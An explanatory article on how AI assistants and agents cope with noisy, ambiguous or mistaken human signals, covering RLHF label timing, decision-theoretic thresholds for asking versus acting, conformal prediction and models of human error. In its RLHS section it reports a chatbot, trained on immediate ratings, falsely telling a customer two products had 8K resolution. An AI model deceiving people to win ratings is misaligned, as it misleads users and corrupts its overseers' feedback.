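# How AI systems handle noisy, ambiguous and uncertain signals from people

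## Why signals from people are unreliable, and two ways to design for it

People tell AI systems what they want by speaking, typing, correcting a result, rating it or choosing between two answers. Each of these is a signal, which the system treats as evidence of what the person wants. Signals can be unreliable because software mishears words, people leave out details that seem obvious to them, and they rate work before checking it. A developer can build a system as if every signal were a correct and complete statement of what the person wants (clean-signal design), or build it to allow for errors and gaps (noise-tolerant design).

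Most of these systems are language models. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, usually on examples of good responses and then on people's judgements. The best-known method for using judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use many labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how well people would like them, and then adjust the assistant until it scores well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the assistant on the labels without a separate reward model. An agent is an AI system that takes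 actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages.

An AI system uses signals from people both as labels during training and as instructions once it is finished. A bad instruction spoils one task, but enough similar bad labels change how the system treats everyone.

### One request and three places for error

Suppose someone dictates "clear out the old reports" to an agent with access to a team's shared folder. The agent does something, the folder looks tidier, and the person taps the thumbs-up.

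The first source of unreliability is channel noise, which corrupts a signal between the person and the system. Examples include typing errors, background sound and speech recognition mistakes. Speech recognition software might turn "old reports" into "all reports", and because both phrases make sense, nothing in the transcript marks the mistake. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) gives figures from AT&T's commercial telephone systems. The software got 77.6% of answers right when it asked for a city and state, and 92.1% when it asked for a yes or no. Much of the trouble came from callers who hesitated, changed the subject or turned to talk to a co-worker. The software also gave each guess a confidence score, but no cut-off on that score excluded all the errors without also rejecting correct answers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since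 2010, but callers still hesitate and talk to co-workers.

Even a perfectly transcribed instruction can be unclear. "Old" could mean more than a year old, from before the last audit, or replaced by a newer version. "Clear out" could mean archive or delete. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that even with its context it does not settle what should be done. If the team had a written rule that reports go to the archive after two years, the same five words would be clear enough. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents cope with faulty requests, sorts the faults into four kinds, all of which could occur here. The goal may be unclear (does the person want disk space, or a folder that is easier to read?), a value such as the cut-off date may be missing, the wording may be ambiguous, or the request may rest on a false premise, for instance that somebody has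 a backup. A false premise is the worst for an agent, since the person sounds certain and the damage may be permanent.

The person then gives a thumbs-up, which sincerely records how they felt when the folder looked tidy. A week later, a colleague looks for a report that no longer exists. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes this problem in RLHF more generally. Its labels are quick comparisons, made separately from whatever the person later does with the answer, so they may be misleading when the consequences arrive late.

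Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced this failure on purpose by training a shopping chatbot that could see the true features of three products when the customer could not. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought a product that failed the stated requirement scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored more the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily but their score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and score rose. A language model played the customers and raters in training, so the experiment shows that this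 failure can happen, but not how often it happens with human raters. A separate online study with people also favoured the chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

Something close to the folder example reportedly happened in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and it deleted about 15 years of family photos, which Apple support later helped to recover. In a screenshot that Futurism quotes, the agent reported that its script had run a delete command on a folder it took to be empty. This suggests that the agent made a mistake in carrying out the request, which clearer instructions from Davidov would probably not have prevented.

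### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Random errors tend to cancel out over many signals, but systematic errors don't, because they all skew the result in the same direction.

A developer wants to know whether an agent should archive old reports or delete them. Assume that people, on reflection, want them archived. Each rater sees both results and labels one as better, with an independent 30% chance of tapping the wrong one through carelessness. Even if no rater becomes more careful, the majority of nine labels is wrong only about 10% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

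Suppose instead that the raters are careful but look at the folder only right afterwards. Deletion leaves the folder tidier, so each rater has a 70% chance of preferring deletion. The majority of nine raters then picks deletion about 90% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost always, so more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

This is hard in practice because the two datasets look alike, with roughly seven in ten raters agreeing in each. The developer can't tell from the labels which situation applies, so someone has to find out what happened to the reports.

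### What conversation and telephone systems taught

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara showed she had understood it. In this process, which they call grounding, both parties work towards a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A listener may fail to notice an utterance, notice it without hearing it properly, or hear it properly without understanding it. A system that hears "all" when the speaker said "old" has failed to hear properly. If it deletes something the speaker wanted archived, it has failed to understand, and a better microphone would not fix that.

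How sure people need to be that they have been understood depends on the purpose of the conversation. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, but people don't usually repeat gossip back. Clark and Brennan also explain why people give rough instructions. Speakers and listeners try to keep their joint effort low, and it often takes less effort to say something approximate and let the other person help repair it than to compose a flawless sentence. Telling a colleague to clear out the old reports is efficient if the colleague helps clarify the request, for example by asking "the 2022 ones?"

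Language models often do not clarify what people mean. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label the turns in logs of people chatting with AI assistants. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%, while 45% of the assistants' turns gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. In a comparison set where a human played the assistant, that human also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the gap between users and assistants is weak evidence of a fault in the AI. Stronger evidence is that users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI assistants and in 3% with the human one, though the tasks were not the same.

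Engineers of spoken-dialogue systems, which handle tasks such as booking a flight by telephone, met the problem early because speech recognition made so many errors. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2013), Young, Gašić and colleagues still put the share of misrecognised words at 15% to 30% in places like cars and public spaces. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (1996) reports that even with a 30% word error rate, talking was considerably more efficient than using the keyboard, given software built to recover from mistakes. Without such software, one error could make a call fail. Williams reprints a conversation in which a caller gives a name, and the system hears "Athens in Akron" and asks whether the caller wants the Athens in Georgia or the one in Greece. The caller eventually has to start over.

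The remedy was to treat the recognised words as evidence about what the person meant. The system keeps a probability for each possible meaning and updates all of them after every turn. Take the folder again, and suppose that before listening the agent gives "all reports" a 10% chance, since few people want to empty a shared folder. Suppose the recogniser outputs "all" 80% of the time when the person says "all", and 20% of the time when the person says "old". After it outputs "all", the probability that the person said "all" is

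(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

so "old" is still the better bet. If the person repeats the request and the recogniser again outputs "all", the figure rises to 0.64. That second step assumes the two errors are independent. If the software mishears this speaker's accent the same way every time, the repetition carries no news and the figure should stay at 0.31. Young and colleagues attach a similar condition to their claim that persistence pays off: the correct reading has to keep appearing somewhere in the recogniser's list of guesses.

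Williams describes a comparison of the two designs in a simulated ticket service with three cities. One controller kept a single best guess about the trip and overwrote it with each new recognition result. The other kept probabilities over all six possible trips. Both performed worse as recognition errors became more common, but the controller that kept probabilities declined less, and the gap between them widened. However, its model of the noise was the same one the simulation used to generate the noise, an advantage that real systems lack.

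### The two designs

Clean-signal design is sometimes an oversight, but there is also a serious case for it. Bao and colleagues complain that most tests of agents adopt an "Oracle Assumption", under which every instruction is correct and unambiguous. Shneiderman (1997), in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, argued that people want software whose response they can predict. A program that infers what they want will sometimes surprise them, and then they have to stop, work out what happened and worry about the next time. Asking permission first helps, but it interrupts their thinking. Shneiderman also doubted that software could easily determine intentions from vague statements, and asked who is responsible for a failure, which promoters of agents tended to avoid discussing. If the system does exactly what a command says, the person who gave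 the command is responsible.

Anthropic's current prompting guide for its Claude models takes a somewhat similar approach. It tells users who want more than the minimum to ask for it explicitly rather than rely on the model to infer it from a vague prompt. This keeps the exchange quick and leaves the wording to the user.

A second argument for strictness comes from network engineering. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, warn against the old advice that internet software should be liberal in what it accepts. When programs silently accept faulty messages, nobody fixes the software that sends them, and eventually every new program has to handle the same fault.

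Neither argument fully applies to an agent that takes spoken orders. Shneiderman's predictability came from having people pick visible objects and actions on a screen and letting them easily reverse what they did. An agent that accepts free-form speech lacks that protection. Thomson and Schinazi allow that flexibility can help where users, especially non-experts, supply the input, and their remedy relies on being able to update the sender. Their argument does apply directly to silent guesses, where a system acts on one reading of an unclear instruction without asking or stating its assumption. The person never learns that the instruction was unclear, and will phrase it the same way next time.

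A noise-tolerant agent has four main options, two of which are to model the noise, as in the calculation above, and to ask the person a question, such as "Archive them or delete them?" Decision theory can be used to calculate whether a question is worth the interruption, but questions also have a less obvious drawback. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people in which those who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood, spent less time checking the result, and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones.

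The agent can also act reversibly and state its assumptions. For example, it could move everything more than two years old into an archive folder, then tell the person the cut-off and how to undo the move. Besides helping with unclear wording, this would limit the damage from a misheard word, a backup that does not exist, or a faulty script like the one in the Davidov case. It does not help when the action cannot be undone, such as sending an email to a client.

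Finally, the developer can discount the feedback by treating an early thumbs-up as weak evidence or using training formulas that allow for some wrong labels. Halving the weight of every thumbs-up lowers the system's confidence, but if most raters preferred the tidier folder, the system still ranks deletion above archiving. To reverse that order, the developer needs a different signal, such as a second rating a month later, after someone has needed one of the reports.

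## Decision theory: when to act, ask or hold back

An agent that receives an unclear request can act on its best guess, ask the person what they meant, or do nothing. Decision theory compares these options by expected value. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. It therefore needs a probability for each thing the person may want and a value for each outcome.

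### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied decision theory to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Based on the estimate, LookOut left the user alone, asked whether they wanted help, or drafted the appointment.

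Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. The expected value of acting is

p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

and the expected value of doing nothing has the same form. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line, and the best option at any p is whichever line is highest there. Taking doing nothing as worth 0, the lines for acting and doing nothing cross at

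p* = (harm of an unwanted action) / (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

Besides acting or doing nothing, a system can ask the person what they want. Asking someone who doesn't want the service usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and asking someone who does want it is slightly worse than simply providing it. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the person wants the service is in the middle of the range. The system should do nothing below a lower threshold, act above a higher one, and ask in between.

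Suppose an agent notices that a shared folder is full of old reports, and nobody has asked it to do anything. Deleting them gains 10 if the team wants them gone and loses 40 if it doesn't. Asking first subtracts 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the team answers truthfully, asking is worth 8 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no. Let p be the probability that the team wants the reports gone. Asking beats doing nothing when 8p − 2(1 − p) > 0, so when p > 0.2. Deleting beats asking when 10p − 40(1 − p) > 8p − 2(1 − p), so when p > 0.95. The agent should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95.

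Horvitz argues that the threshold for acting should depend on the user's situation. It rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz collected data from several users on how long LookOut should wait before offering help, but did not compare LookOut with a version that lacked the thresholds, so the case for them is theoretical.

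### The folder request in numbers

Now suppose that someone has asked the agent to delete the old reports. "Old" could mean more than two years old, or replaced by a newer version. The agent gives its favoured reading probability p. Deleting the right set gains 10 and deleting the wrong set loses 40, so acting at once is worth

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

Acting at once has an expected value of 50p − 40, where p is the probability that the agent's reading is right. This is above 0 only when p is above 0.8. If the person's answer is perfectly reliable, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8 whichever reading is right. Acting at once is better than asking only when 50p − 40 is above 8, which requires p above 0.96. An agent that is 90% sure should still ask, because acting is worth 5 and asking is worth 8.

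If deleted files go to a recycle bin, someone can undo a wrong deletion, so it loses only 1. Acting at once is then worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, which is more than the 8 from asking when p is above 9/11, or about 0.82. The agent can now skip many of its questions, even though its guesses are no better than before.

Answers can also be wrong, since people misread questions and software transcribes replies incorrectly. Suppose p is 0.7, the loss is again 40 points, and the answer is correct 80% of the time whichever reading is right.

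- The favoured reading is right and the answer confirms it with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The agent acts and gains 10, which contributes 5.6.
- The favoured reading is wrong and the answer confirms it anyway with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The agent acts and loses 40, which contributes −2.4.
- The answer contradicts the favoured reading with probability 0.38. The other reading is then right with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. That is short of the 0.8 that would justify acting, so the agent does nothing.

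The total is 5.6 − 2.4 − 2 = 1.2. Doing nothing is worth 0 and acting at once is worth −5, so asking is still the best option, though by much less than when the answer was certain. Better answers raise its value quickly:

| Answers correct | If the answer confirms | If it contradicts | Value after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2 | do nothing: 0 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 6.3 − 1.2 = 5.1 | do nothing: 0 | 3.1 |
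| 100% | 7.0 | switch to the other reading: 3.0 | 8.0 |

When answers are 90% reliable, one that contradicts the likelier reading raises the probability of the other reading to 0.79, which is just too low for the agent to act on. When answers are 100% reliable, the agent can safely switch to the other reading, which is why the value of asking rises so much between 90% and 100%. Below about 74% reliability, asking is worth less than doing nothing.

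With the recycle bin and answers that are 80% correct, acting at once is worth 6.7 and asking is worth 5.8, even if the agent follows whichever answer it gets. So asking can be worse than acting at once when mistakes do little harm and answers are unreliable.

The 80% also has to hold for both readings. In this example, a person who says yes to whatever the agent proposes will be correct 70% of the time, but the agent learns nothing from their answer.

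### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much an answer improves the expected outcome, before subtracting any penalty for asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when in a long task a question is most useful, traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the calculation in a form an agent can run. For each possible answer, the agent updates its probabilities and finds the value of the best action it could then take. It averages those values, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of the best action available now. In the table above, where the best action without asking is to do nothing, this gives 3.2, 5.1 and 10. The agent asks if the result is greater than the penalty for asking.

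An agent can be very uncertain about something that does not affect what it should do. For example, it may not know whether a person thinks of a folder as "the archive" or "the dump". Asking would settle that, but the agent would delete the same files either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its actions would be. Permission matters because an agent may be sure what someone wants and still need their approval.

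In most real tasks, nobody can say exactly how much a missing fact is worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on optimisation problems, where a solver can compute how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Researchers can then score an agent's questions without asking people whether the questions seemed sensible.

The same calculation applies when the agent checks its work with another program instead of a person. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses figures from a 2023 study in which the language model GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. With the payoffs from the folder example, the check avoids seven losses of 40 and gives up one gain of 10. It therefore saves 270 over 100 plans, and is worth running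 if the expense of each check is less than 2.7. But carrying out every plan that passed would still lose 980 in total, so the agent would do better to do nothing.

### Keeping a belief through a conversation

A telephone booking involves many decisions of this kind in a row, and the system may mishear any reply. In 2007 Jason Williams and Steve Young described how to treat the whole call as a single problem, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has a hidden state, here what the caller wants and has just said, a set of actions, such as asking, confirming or booking, and a reward for each action in each state. It also has one set of probabilities for how the state changes from turn to turn and another for what the speech recogniser will output in each state.

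The system can't see the state, so it keeps a set of probabilities, called a belief, covering every possible state. After each turn, it allows for how the state may have changed since its last action, then updates the belief as in the earlier "all reports" calculation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the call, so it can ask a question now to avoid trouble several turns later.

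A system that keeps only the best transcription can go wrong when the recogniser contradicts itself. Suppose, as before, that "all" has a 10% starting chance and the recogniser is right 80% of the time. The person makes the request twice, and the recogniser outputs "old" the first time and "all" the second. The system that overwrites its guess now holds "all" and may empty the folder. A system that maintains a belief over both words is back at a 10% chance of "all", because the two outputs cancel out, assuming the errors are independent and the person hasn't changed their mind.

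The difficulty is the number of possible states. A trip between any two of 1,000 cities on any day of the year has about 365 million, before the system considers anything the caller said. Young and colleagues note that exact models of this kind are computationally intractable, so working systems need approximations. According to Williams, the early evidence that the approach helped came from "toy" dialogue systems.

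Language models now make it possible to try the same approach on open-ended requests. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a system that keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants, written in ordinary language and each given a weight. It picks a guess, has a language model answer a possible question as a user with that intention, and estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer. REVOIR asks only if it estimates that asking is better than acting right away, after accounting for the downsides. It looks only one question ahead, which keeps the calculation manageable but can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

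On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did about 6% better than an agent that always asked. In another test, where the user could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often found that a question added nothing, because acting and being corrected gave it the same information. Dong and colleagues compared their own version of the value-of-information method with agents that ask until their confidence passes a fixed threshold. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18. A different threshold worked best in each setting, whereas the value-of-information method needed no tuning but had to be given the payoffs.

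In the REVOIR experiments, a language model played the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR an internal model of the user that differed from the one used in the test, which is fairer than letting it plan with the exact simulator it would face. However, a simulated user still answers every question and never gets tired of them.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

All of these calculations rely on probabilities, and a language model's probabilities may be badly off. With conformal prediction, a developer can still get a guarantee from them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Here it is for an agent whose developer wants the right action to be among its candidates at least 85% of the time.

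1. The developer collects 400 example requests for which someone has recorded the right action.
2. For each example, the model gives every candidate action a probability. The example's score is 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, rounded up. Suppose that this score is 0.8.
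4. For a new request, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

If the model gives "delete by age" 0.55, "delete replaced versions" 0.30 and "compress everything" 0.15, the set contains the two kinds of deletion.

The guarantee assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the 400 examples. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is at least 341/401, just over 85%. Whenever that happens, the right action is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger and less useful.

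Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this to build KnowNo, a robot planner. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps and adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the procedure above uses the probability it gives to each option's letter to decide which options stay in the set. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it shows them to the person and asks which to choose.

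Ren and colleagues made the guarantee more useful in two ways. The basic version holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one. They therefore chose a stricter cut-off, which gives a 99% chance that a developer's set of 400 examples delivers the promised rate. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right action the lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later robot planner, scores tasks the same way.

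In 50 trials of sorting toy food on a table, with a target of 75%, the robot completed the task 74% of the time. Without help, it completed the task 38% of the time. It asked for help on 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a method that used the model's raw probabilities and got as many plans right. The robot still asked at least one question in 92% of trials. In a separate kitchen task, Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that tended to favour the last letters in the list whatever they stood for. KnowNo still reached its 85% target for correct plans, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

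### Where the guarantee fails

The counting argument holds only if new requests resemble the calibration examples. If a developer calibrates an agent on requests from office staff and then gives it to contractors who use different words for the same files, the new scores no longer fall evenly among the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses synthetic data to show that a change in the mix of groups alone can push the standard method below its promised rate. It offers corrections that depend on a classifier recognising which group an input belongs to. Samani and Atkeson add that a model update can make earlier reliability estimates out of date.

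Even when nothing shifts, the 85% is an average across all requests. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to fall below the target on hard groups and exceed it on easy ones. If 80% of requests are routine and the set contains the right action for 94% of them, the developer can reach 85% overall even though the set contains the right action for only 49% of the rest, which may be the unclear requests.

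Ren and colleagues also assume that the person picks the right option when asked. If the robot asks for help in 67% of tasks and the person picks wrongly in a tenth of those, the success rate could fall by almost seven percentage points. Formal models of human error are meant to handle this, but KnowNo does not include one. KnowNo also relies on the model's text input listing the objects in the room correctly and on the robot being able to carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen trials, about 87% of KnowNo's plans were right, but the robot completed only about three quarters of the tasks.

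Finally, the guarantee weights every failure equally. A robot with a 15% failure rate may fail by fetching the wrong drink or by putting metal in a microwave. With the payoffs from the folder example, an agent that chose the right files 75% of the time and deleted the wrong ones otherwise would meet a 75% target but lose an average of 2.5 per request, before subtracting any penalty for asking questions. Angelopoulos and Bates point to an extension called risk control for cases where some mistakes are worse than others, but someone still has to specify how much worse they are.

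### Where the probabilities and costs come from

Horvitz had 1,000 labelled messages for a classifier that answered one yes-or-no question. General-purpose agents receive requests that nobody has labelled, so Dong and colleagues ask the language model to state its probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the probabilities that a model assigns to the user's words, because typing errors and text length can change them even when the meaning stays the same. Instead, they have a model judge in words how well each guess fits the conversation, though these estimates can also be wrong.

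Small errors in confidence matter because the threshold for acting is so high. Suppose an agent says it is 97% sure about which reports to delete, but is right in only 85% of such cases. It will act without asking because it expects to gain 8.5. But acting is worth only 2.5, and asking would have brought 8 if the answer was reliable. The agent may never discover its mistake, because a system sees only the results of what it does or checks. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend checking a random sample of cases, even among those that look safe.

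Experimenters can write the payoffs into the test. Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth 10 and a correct guess at an animal worth 1. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) states the payoffs in the model's prompt, for example 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one. If refusing scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 8/9 sure. People who ask for a folder to be cleared out don't state the payoffs, though the right decision depends heavily on them. If deleting the wrong reports loses 400 instead of 40, the confidence needed to act without asking rises from 0.96 to about 0.995.

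Horvitz let LookOut's users enter values for each outcome or set the two thresholds directly. That suits a calendar, where the person who sets the threshold also gets the unwanted window. In a shared folder, the person giving the instruction is interrupted, but the loss may fall on a colleague who was not consulted and needs the report next month.

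## Formal models of learning from, and deferring to, people who make mistakes

When people don't state the payoffs, an agent can try to infer them from what they choose, but people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake. The agent therefore needs a model of how often people err, and on which choices.

The most common model is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always. Let r(c) be the reward of choice c, meaning how much the person values its result. Then

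P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r) over all the options)

so the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × r(c)). The coefficient β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. Some papers turn the scale round, so that 0 means perfectly rational, but here a higher β always means fewer mistakes.

### What one choice reveals

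With two options whose rewards differ by d, the formula becomes

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

People therefore err most when the options are nearly equal. Their choices depend only on the product of β and d, so an agent that sees only those choices can't tell a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one.

Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a person values archiving old reports by 1 more than deleting them, or deleting by 1 more than archiving. It watches the person archive three times and delete once. How sure it should be that they prefer archiving depends on β:

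| β | Chance that a single choice matches the preference | Probability of preferring archiving after three choices for it and one against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.998 |

If β is really 0.5 and the agent assumes 3, it is 99.8% sure when it should be 73% sure. Under the earlier payoffs for deleting files, an agent should act without asking only when it is more than 96% sure, so this agent would act without asking and be wrong in more than a quarter of such cases. If β is really 3 and the agent assumes 0.5, it asks an unnecessary question.

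Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the agent assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the folder example, one wrong choice has a probability of 0.27 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 5, where a single careless tap is almost enough to rule out the true reward.

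Ghosal and colleagues also tested how much estimating β helps an agent. In their simulations, a program had to learn which squares of a grid a simulated person valued. It first estimated β by asking for five pieces of feedback on each of four known goals, then used five more to infer an unknown goal. When the person made many mistakes, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and almost as well as knowing the true value.

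The estimate of β also affects what the program should ask for. A demonstration reveals a lot about a reliable person because it involves many choices, but if the person is unreliable, a comparison between two routes is more informative because it leaves less room for uninformative choices. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by giving the controls a slippery response. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The sample was very small, and the method involves telling people what to want during calibration, which is hard to do with users of a finished product.

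### When mistakes follow a pattern

A single β describes how often someone errs but not in which direction. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and found that estimating β still helped when the person was short-sighted or judged a route by its best moment. It did not help when the person was too optimistic about where their moves would lead.

Suppose a person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational will wrongly conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), simulated mistakes of this kind sometimes left the robot further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for this comparison, so overconfidence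 may account for part of the error. In many cases the robot did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect behaviour if the robot models the bias correctly. In one of their simulations, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences merges into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so watching them removed less than 1% of the robot's uncertainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed about half of it.

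Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. A person who always archives reveals that they prefer archiving, but not by how much. If they archive 60% of the time, an agent that knows β can infer that the preference is weak. To do this, the agent needs to observe many choices and have a good estimate of β.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on what flawless behaviour can reveal. Suppose one kind of person needs the old reports, so archiving them is the only good option, while another wants a tidy folder and is equally happy to archive or delete them. The agent initially considers both kinds equally likely, then sees a perfectly rational person archive the reports. The first kind always does this and the second does it half the time, so the probability of the first kind rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. Assuming a higher β cannot raise it further.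 The same limit applies whenever every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival goal. The paper studies a "pragmatic-pedagogic" remedy, in which the person chooses actions partly to teach and the agent interprets them accordingly.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so developers need to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a useless one. Most theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

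Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, in tasks with continuous actions, any set of observed actions could come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the agent's model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the one the agent infers. This hypothetical person has a peculiar habit that affects only the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

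Their optimistic result says that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average difference between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act, expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has already made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. They also assume that only one reward fits the behaviour best.

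Hong and colleagues' experiments included ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and blended it with a near-perfect player, producing a series of increasingly accurate models of the humans. As the models improved, so did the estimate of where the players were trying to land. But each blend moved the model directly towards the right answer, which a researcher who improves a model by guesswork cannot be sure of doing.

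Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate when data is unlimited. Their criterion is whether the inferred reward still correctly ranks policies (rules for what to do in each situation).

| Model of the person | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
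|---|---|---|
| Always chooses optimally | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | A wrong β | Any error, if the person still takes the best action most often in every situation |
| Maximum causal entropy, which trades reward against randomness over the whole task | A wrong weight on randomness | No simple rule |

The tolerance for a wrong β is consistent with the results of Ghosal and colleagues, who studied agents with only a few pieces of feedback. In that case, β determines how quickly the agent abandons its initial beliefs and how confident it becomes. With unlimited choices of one kind, a wrong β only scales the inferred rewards, leaving their order unchanged.

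None of these models is robust to an error about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose someone can save 10 minutes today by deleting the reports or 11 minutes next month by archiving them. If they value a minute next month at 0.9 of a minute today, archiving is worth 9.9 minutes today, so they delete the reports. An agent that assumes 0.95 values archiving at 10.45 minutes and expects them to archive. When they delete the reports, it wrongly concludes that archiving would save them less than about 10.5 minutes.

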